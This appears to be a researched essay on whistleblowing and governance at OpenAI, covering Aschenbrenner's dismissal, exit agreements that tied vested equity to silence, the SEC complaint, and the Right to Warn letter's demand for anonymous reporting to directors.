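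Goldman reports another allegation, that Aschenbrenner told Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of Scale AI, how many specialised AI chips OpenAI had. Several researchers said this happened at a holiday party, and two people said they had overheard the remark. Aschenbrenner and Wang both denied it through spokespeople, and Goldman writes that the alleged exchange was unrelated to the dismissal.

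### Whether the memo led to the dismissal

Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him explicitly that the security memo was a major reason for his dismissal. He recalled the company saying that the memo was "the reason this is a firing and not a warning". When Patel asked whether that meant sharing the memo with the board, Aschenbrenner said it meant the warning he had received for the memo.

By Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI dismissed him for a new offence, the alleged leak, but would have let him keep his job if he had not already had a warning. He was therefore not claiming that OpenAI dismissed him for the memo alone.

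Responding for OpenAI in July 2024, spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns but that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that "we disagree with many of the claims he has since made about our work". Her statement did not mention the HR warning.

The two accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI could mean that it dismissed him for the leak and treated the warning as part of his disciplinary record. Its managers may then sincerely believe that the concern itself played no role. But if he got the warning for sending a memo to directors, sending it still contributed indirectly to his dismissal.

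A third possible explanation is that OpenAI's leaders doubted his loyalty after November 2023. He was one of the few employees who had not signed the letter demanding Altman's return, and The Information described him as an ally of Sutskever. He said that shortly before the dismissal, a company lawyer asked him about his views on AGI and its security, his and his team's loyalty to the company, and what he had done during the attempt to remove Altman. The Times reported that he considered the dismissal politically motivated. If loyalty was the main issue, management may have seen the memo mostly as one more sign that he was not on its side.

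Several kinds of evidence could separate these explanations:

- The written HR warning would show whether OpenAI objected to the memo's recipients, its tone or its content. If it named the board as an improper recipient, that would largely confirm his account of the warning.
- Notes of the dismissal meeting, or a termination letter, could confirm or refute the sentence he attributes to OpenAI.
- The date and purpose of the investigation matter a great deal. He said OpenAI found the brainstorming paper by going through all his digital records, after the lawyer had questioned him. If the company had no suspicion of a leak when it began, the search looks like a hunt for a pretext.
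- Other employees also shared papers with outsiders, if he is right about the norm. OpenAI's treatment of those without a prior warning would show how much the warning counted.

None of this is public. One possible comparison is Pavel Izmailov, a reasoning researcher who had spent time on the safety team. The Information reported that OpenAI also dismissed him for alleged leaking. His case makes it a little more plausible that OpenAI was searching for leaks generally and did not single out Aschenbrenner because of the memo. But it is hard to conclude much from his case without knowing what he allegedly leaked.

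Some features of Aschenbrenner's account make it more credible. It is specific, and it includes details that don't flatter him, such as his lack of tact and his failure to remember the recipients. He said OpenAI had promoted him only a few months earlier, on Sutskever's recommendation, which is some evidence that poor performance wasn't the real reason for his dismissal. He also turned down equity worth close to $1 million because he would have had to sign an exit agreement to get it.

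On the other hand, Aschenbrenner had reasons to present himself well. He published a long series of essays about AGI on the same day as the interview and was launching an investment firm based on the same ideas. The readers and investors he wanted would think better of him if he had been dismissed for warning about Chinese espionage rather than for carelessness. The blogger Zvi wrote in *OpenAI #8* that the case looked like retaliation if the account was true and complete, but he reminded readers that they had heard only one side.

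HR probably warned Aschenbrenner over the memo, and the warning probably counted against him later. OpenAI has had a strong incentive to contradict such a specific claim, but its published reply was general. It is much less certain that he would have kept his job without the warning, because that claim depends on his own recollection of one sentence from the private meeting where OpenAI dismissed him.

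In October 2026, after dismissing three more safety researchers over their handling of information, OpenAI made the broader claim that "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Aschenbrenner's case obviously challenges that claim.

### How well the direct route worked

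The memo succeeded as a way to reach directors and got a better result than many internal reports do. Aschenbrenner did not need a manager's permission to send it, and the directors apparently took it seriously enough to question leaders, and seem to have done so quickly.

Aschenbrenner had already shown the memo to colleagues and leaders under his own name, so any leader who heard similar points from a director could guess where they came from. To test his claims, the directors had to talk to the managers he was criticising, and they may have named him or asked questions that gave him away. By contrast, secrecy protected the sources of Sutskever's memo but made its allegations hard to check.

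Nobody had a duty to answer Aschenbrenner, and he mentioned no reply from the directors. He learned mainly from management's anger that they had read the memo. He also did not say whether any director knew about the HR warning or tried to have it withdrawn. A director who wanted to hear from other employees had good reason to intervene, since colleagues who learned of the warning would hesitate to write to the board.

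His legal protection was also weak. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who report legal violations, but it is not obviously illegal for a company to protect its own secrets poorly. Aschenbrenner accepted that the company had "no obligation to keep me on staff" and said it would have been reasonable to part ways openly over their disagreements.

The anonymous Integrity Line did not open until the month Aschenbrenner was dismissed. It might not have kept him anonymous, since anyone who had seen his signed memo would probably have recognised him.

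## Exit agreements that tied equity to silence, and the complaint to the SEC

Aschenbrenner turned down equity when he left OpenAI because he would have had to sign an exit agreement to get it. Outsiders knew little about such agreements until 17 May 2024, when Kelsey Piper described one in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. Former employees who signed could not criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms within a week, but by July at least one whistleblower had asked the SEC to investigate them.

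### What a departing employee had to sign

On 22 May, Vox published a second article based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. They show how the arrangement worked:

1. An employee received much of her pay as units, a form of equity that vested over time. Staff at start-ups generally regard vested equity as theirs, like salary they have already received.
2. Under the incorporation documents of the company that handled OpenAI's equity, a former employee who did not sign a general release within 60 days lost her vested units.
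3. When she left, OpenAI sent her a letter stating the 60-day condition, together with the exit papers. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after only seven days.
4. If she asked for more time, OpenAI pushed back. A representative told one employee who wanted two more weeks that not signing "could impact your equity".
5. If she hired a lawyer and still refused, OpenAI could change the threat. It told one former employee that he could keep his units but could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales at which staff of a private company can turn equity into cash.

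The incorporation documents gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who could sell in a tender offer. They also let it reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero.

A general release usually means a waiver of legal claims, so an employee who saw the term when she joined had little reason to expect a ban on criticism. OpenAI's release contained one, and *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the main clauses. The employee promised not to make disparaging statements about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". She also promised to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". If she broke either promise, she would be liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur, with no upper limit.

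It is doubtful how far a court would have enforced this. One former employee who had signed and gone on to work at METR, which tests AI models, commented under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that, according to later legal advice, the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. They had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable or factual criticism. But someone with a week to decide could hardly rely on that, and a lawsuit against a company with OpenAI's resources would be expensive even for an employee who won.

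According to Vox, OpenAI also offered departing employees nothing new in return for the promises, only the equity they had already vested. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Some of the exit terms were more ordinary. *OpenAI Fallout* (2024), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, cites a person whose job involves writing employment agreements, who said that employees who get equity should expect a nondisparagement clause. But this person objected to the seven-day deadline and said that 21 days would not be unusual. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI always extended the deadline when people challenged it.

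### A worked example

Suppose a safety researcher leaves OpenAI with vested units she could sell for $2 million at the next tender offer. She doesn't plan to attack the company, but she worries about how it tests its models and might want to say so one day.

If she signs, she can sell her units for $2 million but must keep quiet. If she refuses and OpenAI cancels the units, she loses them. If she refuses and OpenAI only excludes her from tender offers, she keeps units worth $2 million on paper but may have no way to sell them for years.

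Even if she thinks OpenAI is bluffing and puts the chance of losing her $2 million in equity at 10%, refusing costs her $200,000 on average. At 1%, it still costs her $20,000. In exchange, she keeps the right to make criticisms she may never want to make. Most people would sign, and OpenAI would pay nothing for their silence because they had already earned the equity.

Employees with more vested equity also stand to lose more by refusing to sign. Senior and early employees usually have the most equity, and they are likely to know the most about how the company makes decisions.

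### Kokotajlo's refusal and Altman's apology

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, was one of the few who refused to sign. He wrote that he quit "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". Piper reported that he had publicly confirmed giving up what would probably have been a huge sum of money by leaving without signing. Because he hadn't signed, he could talk about the agreement, unlike those who had.

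At least three other former employees, Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger, were also free of the terms, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. Either they had not signed the agreement or OpenAI had not offered it to them.

After Piper's first article appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources said that, as they understood it, this was a change of policy. When she asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

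The next day, Altman admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision on cancelling equity, said that OpenAI had never used it, and promised to fix it. He called the episode one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier. He took the blame for how long it had gone unnoticed.

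The documents that Vox published four days later made these statements harder to accept, because executives had signed them:

| Document | Relevant terms | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation documents of the equity holding company, 10 April 2023 | Loss of vested units without a release; company discretion over tender offers | Sam Altman, chief executive |
| Separation letter | Sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units | Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
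| Exit agreement | Confidentiality and nondisparagement, in return for vested equity | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |

All three signatures on the signature page of the incorporation documents were Altman's. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* said the documents suggested that he "did know".

Altman's signature on the documents shows that he approved the company's power to cancel equity, but it doesn't quite prove that he knew about it. Chief executives sign long legal documents that they haven't read closely, and Altman may have relied on his lawyers. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the documents without his knowledge, and the company didn't answer directly.

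It is much harder to believe that nobody in management knew. Staff were emailing former employees about their equity that spring, and Lightcap signed exit papers with the old clauses as late as 29 April, according to Zvi. Zvi also says OpenAI claimed to have noticed the problem in February, which would mean it kept using the papers for about two months afterward. By Kwon's account, the delay was only a week or two.

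Altman was the only one of the four signatories who also sat on the non-profit's board in April 2023. Nothing public shows whether the other directors had seen the terms.

### Whom OpenAI released

Altman and other executives answered questions about the contract at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed, according to CNBC. OpenAI also removed the nondisparagement clause from its standard exit papers.

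The release did not cover former employees whose nondisparagement terms were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees. Zvi thought some senior people might have negotiated mutual terms when they left.

No case has come to light in which OpenAI took vested equity from someone. If the company's statements are accurate, even Kokotajlo kept the units he had expected to lose. The terms still put pressure on departing employees to stay silent, because they threatened the loss of their equity.

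Several former employees were unsure how free the messages had made them:

- The wording varied. One person's email released them from the nondisparagement and nonsolicitation terms (the latter usually ban recruiting former colleagues) but from nothing else. Another person's email said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement.
- The original agreement allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides, so the recipient who had moved to METR wondered what legal status an email had.
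- The secrecy clause could outlast the release. One recipient wanted to announce that he was free, then noticed that he was still bound not to mention the agreement. He asked human resources for permission to disclose it and got it.
- The messages did not mention tender offers. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". As Zvi pointed out, this did not rule out treating people differently according to what they had signed.

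*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that over 500 people might have signed exit agreements, but by about the start of June only five had said publicly that OpenAI had released them. The secrecy problem may partly explain the gap, and many people probably didn't want to discuss an old contract in public. A court would probably be reluctant to let OpenAI enforce a clause after the company had told people in writing that it wouldn't. According to Senator Warren's office, OpenAI had told senators by 31 July that it had voided the nondisparagement provisions for all current and former employees.

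AIWI reports that Anthropic, a rival AI company, also removed nondisparagement terms from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce existing ones against employees who raised safety concerns.

### The complaint to the SEC

OpenAI's changes did not satisfy everyone who had complained about its contracts. One or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC, and on 1 July 2024 their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, wrote to the commission's chair, Gary Gensler, to press for an investigation. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* revealed the seven-page letter on 13 July. The letter went beyond the dispute over exit agreements to cover OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements.

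KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from Kohn's law firm, lists four alleged violations. In plain words:

- **Nondisparagement without an exception.** OpenAI forbade employees to disparage it and did not exempt reports of securities violations to the SEC. An employee who told the SEC that OpenAI had misled its investors might therefore break her contract.
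- **Prior consent.** Employees needed OpenAI's permission before they gave confidential information to federal authorities. Anyone who asked for it would reveal that she was thinking of reporting the company.
- **Secrecy about the agreements.** Employees had to keep the agreements confidential even though the terms themselves broke securities law. That would make it hard to show a regulator the evidence.
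- **Giving up rewards.** Employees had to waive the money that Congress had meant whistleblowers to receive. The SEC pays people whose information leads to large penalties a share of what it collects, partly to make up for the risk to their careers.

The public can't fully check these claims because the complaint and the contracts attached to it are confidential. Vox's documents support some of the claims, since they include a broad nondisparagement clause and a secrecy clause, but they don't show what OpenAI's other agreements required.

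Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure agreement and to fine the company for each improper agreement. He also asked it to make OpenAI tell past and current employees about the violations and their right to report, and correct its "culture of secrecy". In the separate *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, Kohn (2024) said the complaint also sought an investigation into any misconduct that the agreements might have frightened employees out of disclosing.

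### Rule 21F-17 and private companies

The complaint relied mainly on Rule 21F-17, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) describes as the SEC's ban on impeding reports of potential securities violations. A company can violate the rule by enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to impede such reports.

Unlike most of Sarbanes-Oxley, the rule covers privately held companies such as OpenAI, because it applies to any "person" who impedes a report. Private companies also sell securities and can defraud the buyers. Whistleblower Network News, a site that promotes Kohn's book on whistleblowing, says the rules invoked in the complaint cover "privately held LLCs". The site is not a neutral source, but the SEC has acted on this view. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements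 that made departing employees waive whistleblower awards.

An employee also doesn't have to show that the company punished her. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality statement that employees had to sign in internal investigations. The SEC knew of no employee whom the wording had stopped from reporting. OpenAI's assurance that it never cancelled any equity would therefore not be a complete defence.

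Fixing the contracts would not rule out sanctions either. Kohn pointed out in his letter that the SEC had sanctioned KBR even though the company had agreed to change the wording and contact people who had signed it. He also cited a much larger penalty from January 2024, when J.P. Morgan agreed to pay $18 million over confidentiality terms in its agreements with clients.

Even $18 million would have been only roughly 0.02% of OpenAI's value, which Vox put at about $80 billion in May 2024. An order to notify all past and present employees of their right to report might have had more effect.

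Like section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the rule doesn't apply just because a model is dangerous. It helps a worried researcher only if the company has also misled investors about the danger.

By early October 2026 the SEC had announced no charge, fine or settlement involving OpenAI over these agreements. The agency doesn't normally disclose investigations and can close them without explanation, so we can't tell from the lack of a public outcome whether it found the complaint weak.

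### The questions from Congress

In a letter of 22 July 2024, U.S. Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent nondisparagement agreements. They also asked the company to remove any other terms that could penalise employees who spoke publicly, including its power to stop them selling equity. The latter request covered the tender offers, which the May release had not mentioned. Kohn thought the requests were still "not sufficient" to undo the chilling effect on staff, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024).

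Kwon replied for OpenAI on 31 July. He pledged not to enforce nondisparagement agreements against current or former employees except in specific cases, as NDTV reported. He also told the senators about the company's Integrity Line and its employee handbook, which prohibited retaliation and made clear that staff could report to any government agency.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who has campaigned against restrictive nondisclosure agreements for years, had obtained Kohn's letter from whistleblowers. His office shared a copy with the press, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. On 1 August, after his staff had twice spoken to OpenAI's, Grassley (2024) sent Altman three questions:

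- Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions, and could he see the new versions?
- How many requests had it received since 2023 from employees who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities, and which had it permitted?
- How many SEC investigations had it faced since 2023, and how had they ended?

The second question was the most useful of the three because the answer would have shown whether the alleged consent requirement had ever been applied. A list of refusals would have damaged OpenAI, but an answer of zero would have been ambiguous, since employees might have had nothing to report or been afraid to ask for consent.

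Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan sent OpenAI a longer list of requests on 8 August. They asked for every version of the handbook since January 2022 and copies of the company's messages telling employees about the changes. They also asked which document would govern if the handbook conflicted with an employee's contract.

OpenAI's defence depends heavily on whether a court would follow the company's handbook, which allowed reports to government, or a signed contract with stricter terms. An employee who had signed such a contract would have had to guess which one applied. Kwon's letter described the handbook as it stood in July 2024, so it didn't establish what employees had been told in earlier years. OpenAI does not seem to have published replies to Grassley or to Warren and Trahan.

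### Trade secrets and lawful reports

OpenAI has better arguments for confidentiality than for nondisparagement. A former employee may know how the company trains its models, and that knowledge could save a rival a lot of time and money. Aschenbrenner's memo argued that OpenAI did too little to protect such secrets. A company that takes his warning seriously has to restrict what its staff can tell outsiders, including after they leave.

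But OpenAI can protect its trade secrets without banning criticism or requiring people to get its consent before they talk to a regulator. A former employee can say that OpenAI rushed its safety tests without revealing how any model works. The Defend Trade Secrets Act already lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. Kohn's complaint also invoked that statute, according to Whistleblower Network News.

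### What the agreements meant for the board

Former employees can be unusually valuable to directors because they know the company from the inside and no longer have to please a manager or fear dismissal. The anonymous letter of November 2023 asked the board to invite private statements from people who had left. If former employees really did write it, many of the people they had in mind had probably signed a promise not to criticise the company.

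It isn't clear that the promise covered a private letter to a director. The clause applied to statements made to a "third party" and calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. A director is arguably not a third party, so a lawyer could have made a good case that such a letter was allowed. A departing employee who sent one would still have taken a risk, because management decided who could sell equity. If her letter criticised management, the people she was complaining about could have made her units worthless in practice by barring her from selling them.

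The secrecy clause could also mislead directors. Those who didn't know about the agreements couldn't tell whether former employees were content or contractually bound to keep quiet, so they might reasonably have concluded from the small number of complaints that few former employees had any.

Former directors may have faced similar terms. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* raised the possibility that Helen Toner had signed an agreement, though it had no evidence that she had. Holden Karnofsky, another former director, confirmed that he had not signed one.

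Some former employees spoke more openly after May 2024. In June, William Saunders signed the "Right to Warn" letter, whose first demand was an end to agreements that forbid criticism over risks. In September, he told a Senate committee that he had resigned because he "lost faith" that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own (Saunders, 2024).

Ending the nondisparagement clause removed only some of the pressure on former employees to stay silent. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the public allegations that accompanied the June letter thin, and noted that agreements the signatories had to make for their jobs might explain why. The former employee who had moved to METR thought confidentiality agreements restricted safety criticism more than nondisparagement clauses did, because they cover anything a person learned inside the company. A researcher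 released from the nondisparagement clause in May 2024 could say publicly that she had lost confidence in OpenAI's safety testing, but she might still have been unable to describe the test result that changed her mind.

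## The Right to Warn letter's demand for anonymous reports to the board

OpenAI's staff still had confidentiality agreements after the company dropped its nondisparagement clause. On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI began releasing former employees from the clause, 13 people who had worked at leading AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to give staff safe ways to report dangers, including anonymously to the board.

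Eleven of the letter's 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Six signatories withheld their names.

| Employer | Signed by name | Signed anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current staff | None | 4 |
| OpenAI, former staff | Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Daniel Ziegler | 2 |
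| Google DeepMind | Neel Nanda (current), Ramana Kumar (former) | None |

Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

Kokotajlo said the four current OpenAI employees who signed stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation, according to a New York Times article that ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance*. They were a tiny share of the company's staff, but the most frightened employees might not have signed even anonymously. Nanda, who used his name while still working at Google DeepMind, said he had nothing to warn about and wanted to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI. Ziegler, who organised the letter with Kokotajlo, told the Associated Press that he hadn't feared speaking out internally when he worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2021, according to Newsday. Either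 the atmosphere had changed since then or the fear of speaking out depended on who was speaking and about what.

Raising a concern with the top of the company did not always lead to change. In 2023 Kokotajlo told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety". By Kokotajlo's account, Altman claimed to agree, but not much changed.

### What the signatories asked for

They called on AI companies to commit to four principles:

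1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will help set up an anonymous process for reporting concerns about risk.
3. It will let staff discuss risks openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

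Of the Right to Warn letter's demands, the one for an anonymous process most directly concerned OpenAI's directors. The letter called on each company to help create a "verifiably anonymous" process through which staff, including those who had left, could take "risk-related concerns" to its directors, to regulators and to a suitable independent body with relevant expertise. OpenAI had already met part of the letter's demand about criticism by changing its exit agreements.

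A concern could be "risk-related" even if no law had been broken, because many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. They pointed out that the companies themselves acknowledged that these risks were serious. One of the references in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* quotes OpenAI's statement that "we are going to operate as if these risks are existential".

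### What verifiable anonymity requires

The letter doesn't define "verifiably anonymous", but "verifiably" presumably means that a sender can confirm beforehand that the company could not identify her even if it tried. If the company runs a hotline and promises not to look for her name, she is anonymous only as long as it keeps that promise. An outside organisation would probably have to run the system on its own servers and let independent security experts inspect it. A sender would also need to reach it from her own device, since an employer can monitor a work laptop, and the system should remove hidden data, such as her name, from any files she attaches.

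Directors also need to verify that the sender really works at the company. The anonymous letter that Musk promoted in November 2023 was hard to use partly because nobody could tell whether former employees had written it. Cryptographic methods such as ring signatures can prove that someone on a list of people signed a message without revealing who. Readers of the Right to Warn letter simply had to trust the organisers that its six unnamed signatories had worked at OpenAI.

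Even if the reporting software works perfectly, the content of a report can reveal who sent it. Suppose OpenAI has promised to test whether each new model can help carry out a cyberattack, and a team skips the test to meet a launch date. Only five people know: the manager who decided to skip it, three researchers, and the engineer who had scheduled it. One of the researchers reports it through a secure system.

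A director then asks the manager whether the test took place. The software hid the sender among hundreds of employees, but the manager knows from the report's content that only four people besides him could have written it. If he remembers that one researcher argued against skipping the test, he can make a fairly good guess that she sent it. He may also guess wrong and punish a colleague who said nothing. California's section 1102.5 would protect that colleague only if the suspected report concerned a violation of law.

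There are some ways to reduce the problem:

- The director could ask for the complete testing records of the last few launches without mentioning the skipped test. This looks like a routine check, especially if directors make such requests regularly.
- The researcher could write only that a team skipped a required test before a recent launch. That protects her better, but the directors will find it harder to check and management will find it easier to deny.
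- The company could let more employees see its testing records. If 100 people can see that a result is missing, any of them could have reported it. But this works only if they had access before the report.

A concern is easier to report anonymously when many people could have noticed the problem. In September 2024, Saunders told senators about long periods when vulnerabilities at OpenAI would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4 (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). Not all of those engineers would have known about the vulnerabilities, but a manager who read an anonymous report about them would have had far more than four suspects.

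Even with software that lets employees report anonymously, a company can't promise that nobody will guess who wrote a report from a small team, so members of such a team also need protection from retaliation.

### Why the letter names regulators, outside experts and former staff

The letter's signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". A board can question the chief executive, demand documents and delay a launch, so it can often act faster than anyone outside the company. But its members get most of their information from management and may share management's view of the risk.

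A regulator doesn't depend on the company's managers and may be able to compel them to act. But in June 2024, an American regulator might have had no rule to apply. Kokotajlo told TIME that the industry was "not really regulated", so there were no rules about many of the potentially dangerous things companies could do. An expert organisation could judge whether the skipped test mattered, but it couldn't make OpenAI run it. Its opinion would be most useful to directors or officials who could act but didn't understand the test.

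The signatories didn't name an organisation to receive the reports or explain who would choose it. This matters because a body that OpenAI selected and paid might hesitate to embarrass the company. The organisation would also need access to unreleased models and test records, which OpenAI could withhold unless a law required it to share them.

The letter is right to include former employees in this demand. Seven of the eleven OpenAI signatories had already left. Someone who resigns over safety may have more to tell the directors than most current staff, and the company can no longer fire her. But she is usually still bound by the confidentiality terms she accepted when she joined. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* reports that Kokotajlo said he was. Without a channel for former staff, she may have no permitted way to describe what she saw. Including former staff also protects current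 staff, because more people could have made any given report. If two people who knew about the skipped test had since left the company, the manager would have to consider six possible sources.

### When employees could go public

The letter's protection for public disclosure depends on whether an adequate anonymous process exists. The signatories accepted that employees should use such a process first once it is in place, and that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. Until it is in place, employees "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

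This gives companies a reason to build a good channel for reporting concerns, since having one can reduce leaks. According to Zvi, Saunders and Ziegler explained that the aim was to create a procedure people would actually use. Zvi added that OpenAI, at least, probably wouldn't create one unless there were consequences for failing to.

Under the Right to Warn letter, an adequate process had to be anonymous and reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Even an excellent hotline to the directors alone would not have met this standard.

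It is much less clear when a process has "failed". Suppose the directors investigate the skipped test and conclude that an earlier test covered the same danger, but the researcher disagrees. The process may have failed, or it may have worked and reached an answer she dislikes. The letter sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't say who decides whether the process has failed. One workable rule would let her go public if nobody answered within a fixed time, or if the independent organisation agreed with her and the company still did nothing. Without such a rule, a company that signed up could not know what it had promised.

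### The dispute with Joshua Achiam

Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, criticised the letter in detail on the day it came out. He agreed that some form of whistleblower protection had to exist, but he thought the signatories were asking for "carte blanche" to reveal whatever they personally judged necessary. He called that "obviously crazy" and would have preferred a narrow right to discuss risk without revealing confidential material.

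His worry about confidential information is serious. Suppose a test shows that a model can help plan a biological attack. The most convincing evidence might be the questions and answers from the test, which could also help an attacker. Nobody can withdraw them after publication, and the employee who publishes them may not know about a safeguard that another team is building. Aschenbrenner's warning about foreign theft supports this worry, because a rival government can read whatever an employee makes public.

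Achiam's description of the policy as "carte blanche" omits the letter's conditions. Only risk-related disclosures would be protected, and employees would be expected to use an adequate internal process first if one existed. But OpenAI had no process in June 2024 that met the signatories' standard, so if it had adopted the four principles then, employees could have taken risk-related concerns public immediately. Achiam's description was more accurate about the policy's immediate effect than its long-term effect.

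Zvi thought the other three principles should be uncontroversial but that this one went too far. He preferred that an employee who saw an extreme danger break the rules and accept the consequences. But he thought it highly reasonable to ask that companies at least not sue people for sounding the alarm.

Achiam also thought the letter would damage trust. He argued that product staff would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if those researchers might later talk about what they had heard. According to TIME, he wrote that colleagues had to know "we will keep their confidences" and called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation". If he was right, the policy could defeat its own purpose, because researchers shut out of launch meetings would not learn that a team had skipped a test.

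Amanda Askell, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that colleagues had invited her into launch discussions even though they knew she might delay or stop the launch. They trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience is good evidence that people can work with a colleague who raises objections, but she was describing objections raised inside the company, and Achiam was mainly worried about disclosure outside it. A confidential report to directors should damage trust less than a public one, though managers might still resent a colleague who bypassed them.

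Achiam also claimed that laboratory leaders had always let staff discuss AI risk in public, provided they didn't reveal confidential information. The four current OpenAI employees who signed were evidently less confident of this, because they withheld their names even though the letter revealed no technical secrets.

Hilton explained the signatories' case with an example similar to the skipped test. He considered OpenAI's Preparedness Framework "well-drafted and thorough", but said that commercial pressure might leave the teams carrying it out too little time. An employee who saw the company break a commitment, he said, would have "no one to turn to but the company itself". He credited OpenAI with withdrawing its threats to equity, but noted that employees could still fear being fired and sued for damages.

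### Disagreements and directors' expertise

Researchers often disagree about how much testing is enough, and someone who loses an argument with her manager could present it to the board as a warning. Anonymity would make this easier because she would risk nothing if the complaint proved weak. The signatories' list of risks ranges from inequality and misinformation to human extinction, so an employee could describe almost any important product decision as "risk-related".

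Hilton's emphasis on broken commitments suggests one way to sort such reports. Directors can check the records to see whether the company skipped a test it had promised, but an employee's view that the company should test more is an opinion, though it may be correct. A board could investigate the factual claims first and ask experts to review a sample of the rest. It shouldn't reject every report that alleges no broken commitment, because the company may have no rules for some of the worst dangers.

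Even a factual report can be hard to judge. Most company directors can't tell whether the skipped cyberattack test matters if the model had already failed a much easier one, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, did not join OpenAI's board until August 2024. If the directors asked management, they would be relying on the people who had skipped the test. The independent organisation in the letter is a reasonable solution, provided it answers to the directors or a regulator and not to the managers involved.

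Other critics wanted the letter to be about the dangers themselves. CASMI's *The Open Letter*, from a research centre at Northwestern University, called it disappointing that the signatories wrote about nondisclosure agreements instead of warning people about bias, misinformation or loss of control. Platformer similarly wrote that they had "surprisingly little to say about what safe development might actually look like". The letter does contain little evidence of particular dangers at OpenAI, but the signatories were asking for a safe way to provide that evidence.

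### Whether OpenAI's hotline and the SSC met the demand

OpenAI's spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". In her reported statements, she neither accepted nor rejected the four principles. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, the company pointed to its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, and to the new Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* reported that the company also mentioned regular question-and-answer sessions with the board and office hours with company leaders.

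The hotline accepted anonymous reports and came closest to what the signatories wanted. But OpenAI had not yet published its whistleblowing policy, so outsiders couldn't tell whether reports reached directors or whether the line accepted safety concerns that involved no misconduct. OpenAI said the line was for "employees and contractors" and did not mention people who had left. It also gave no indication that reports would go to a regulator or an independent organisation, or that senders could verify their anonymity.

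The SSC was a week old, and OpenAI had announced no way for employees to report to it anonymously. Altman was also a member, so if the researcher in the example believed that Altman had pushed the team to skip the test, a report to the full committee would have gone to Altman. Saunders told TIME that Altman seemed to need a seat on every body that could oversee him, "and nobody can say no to him".

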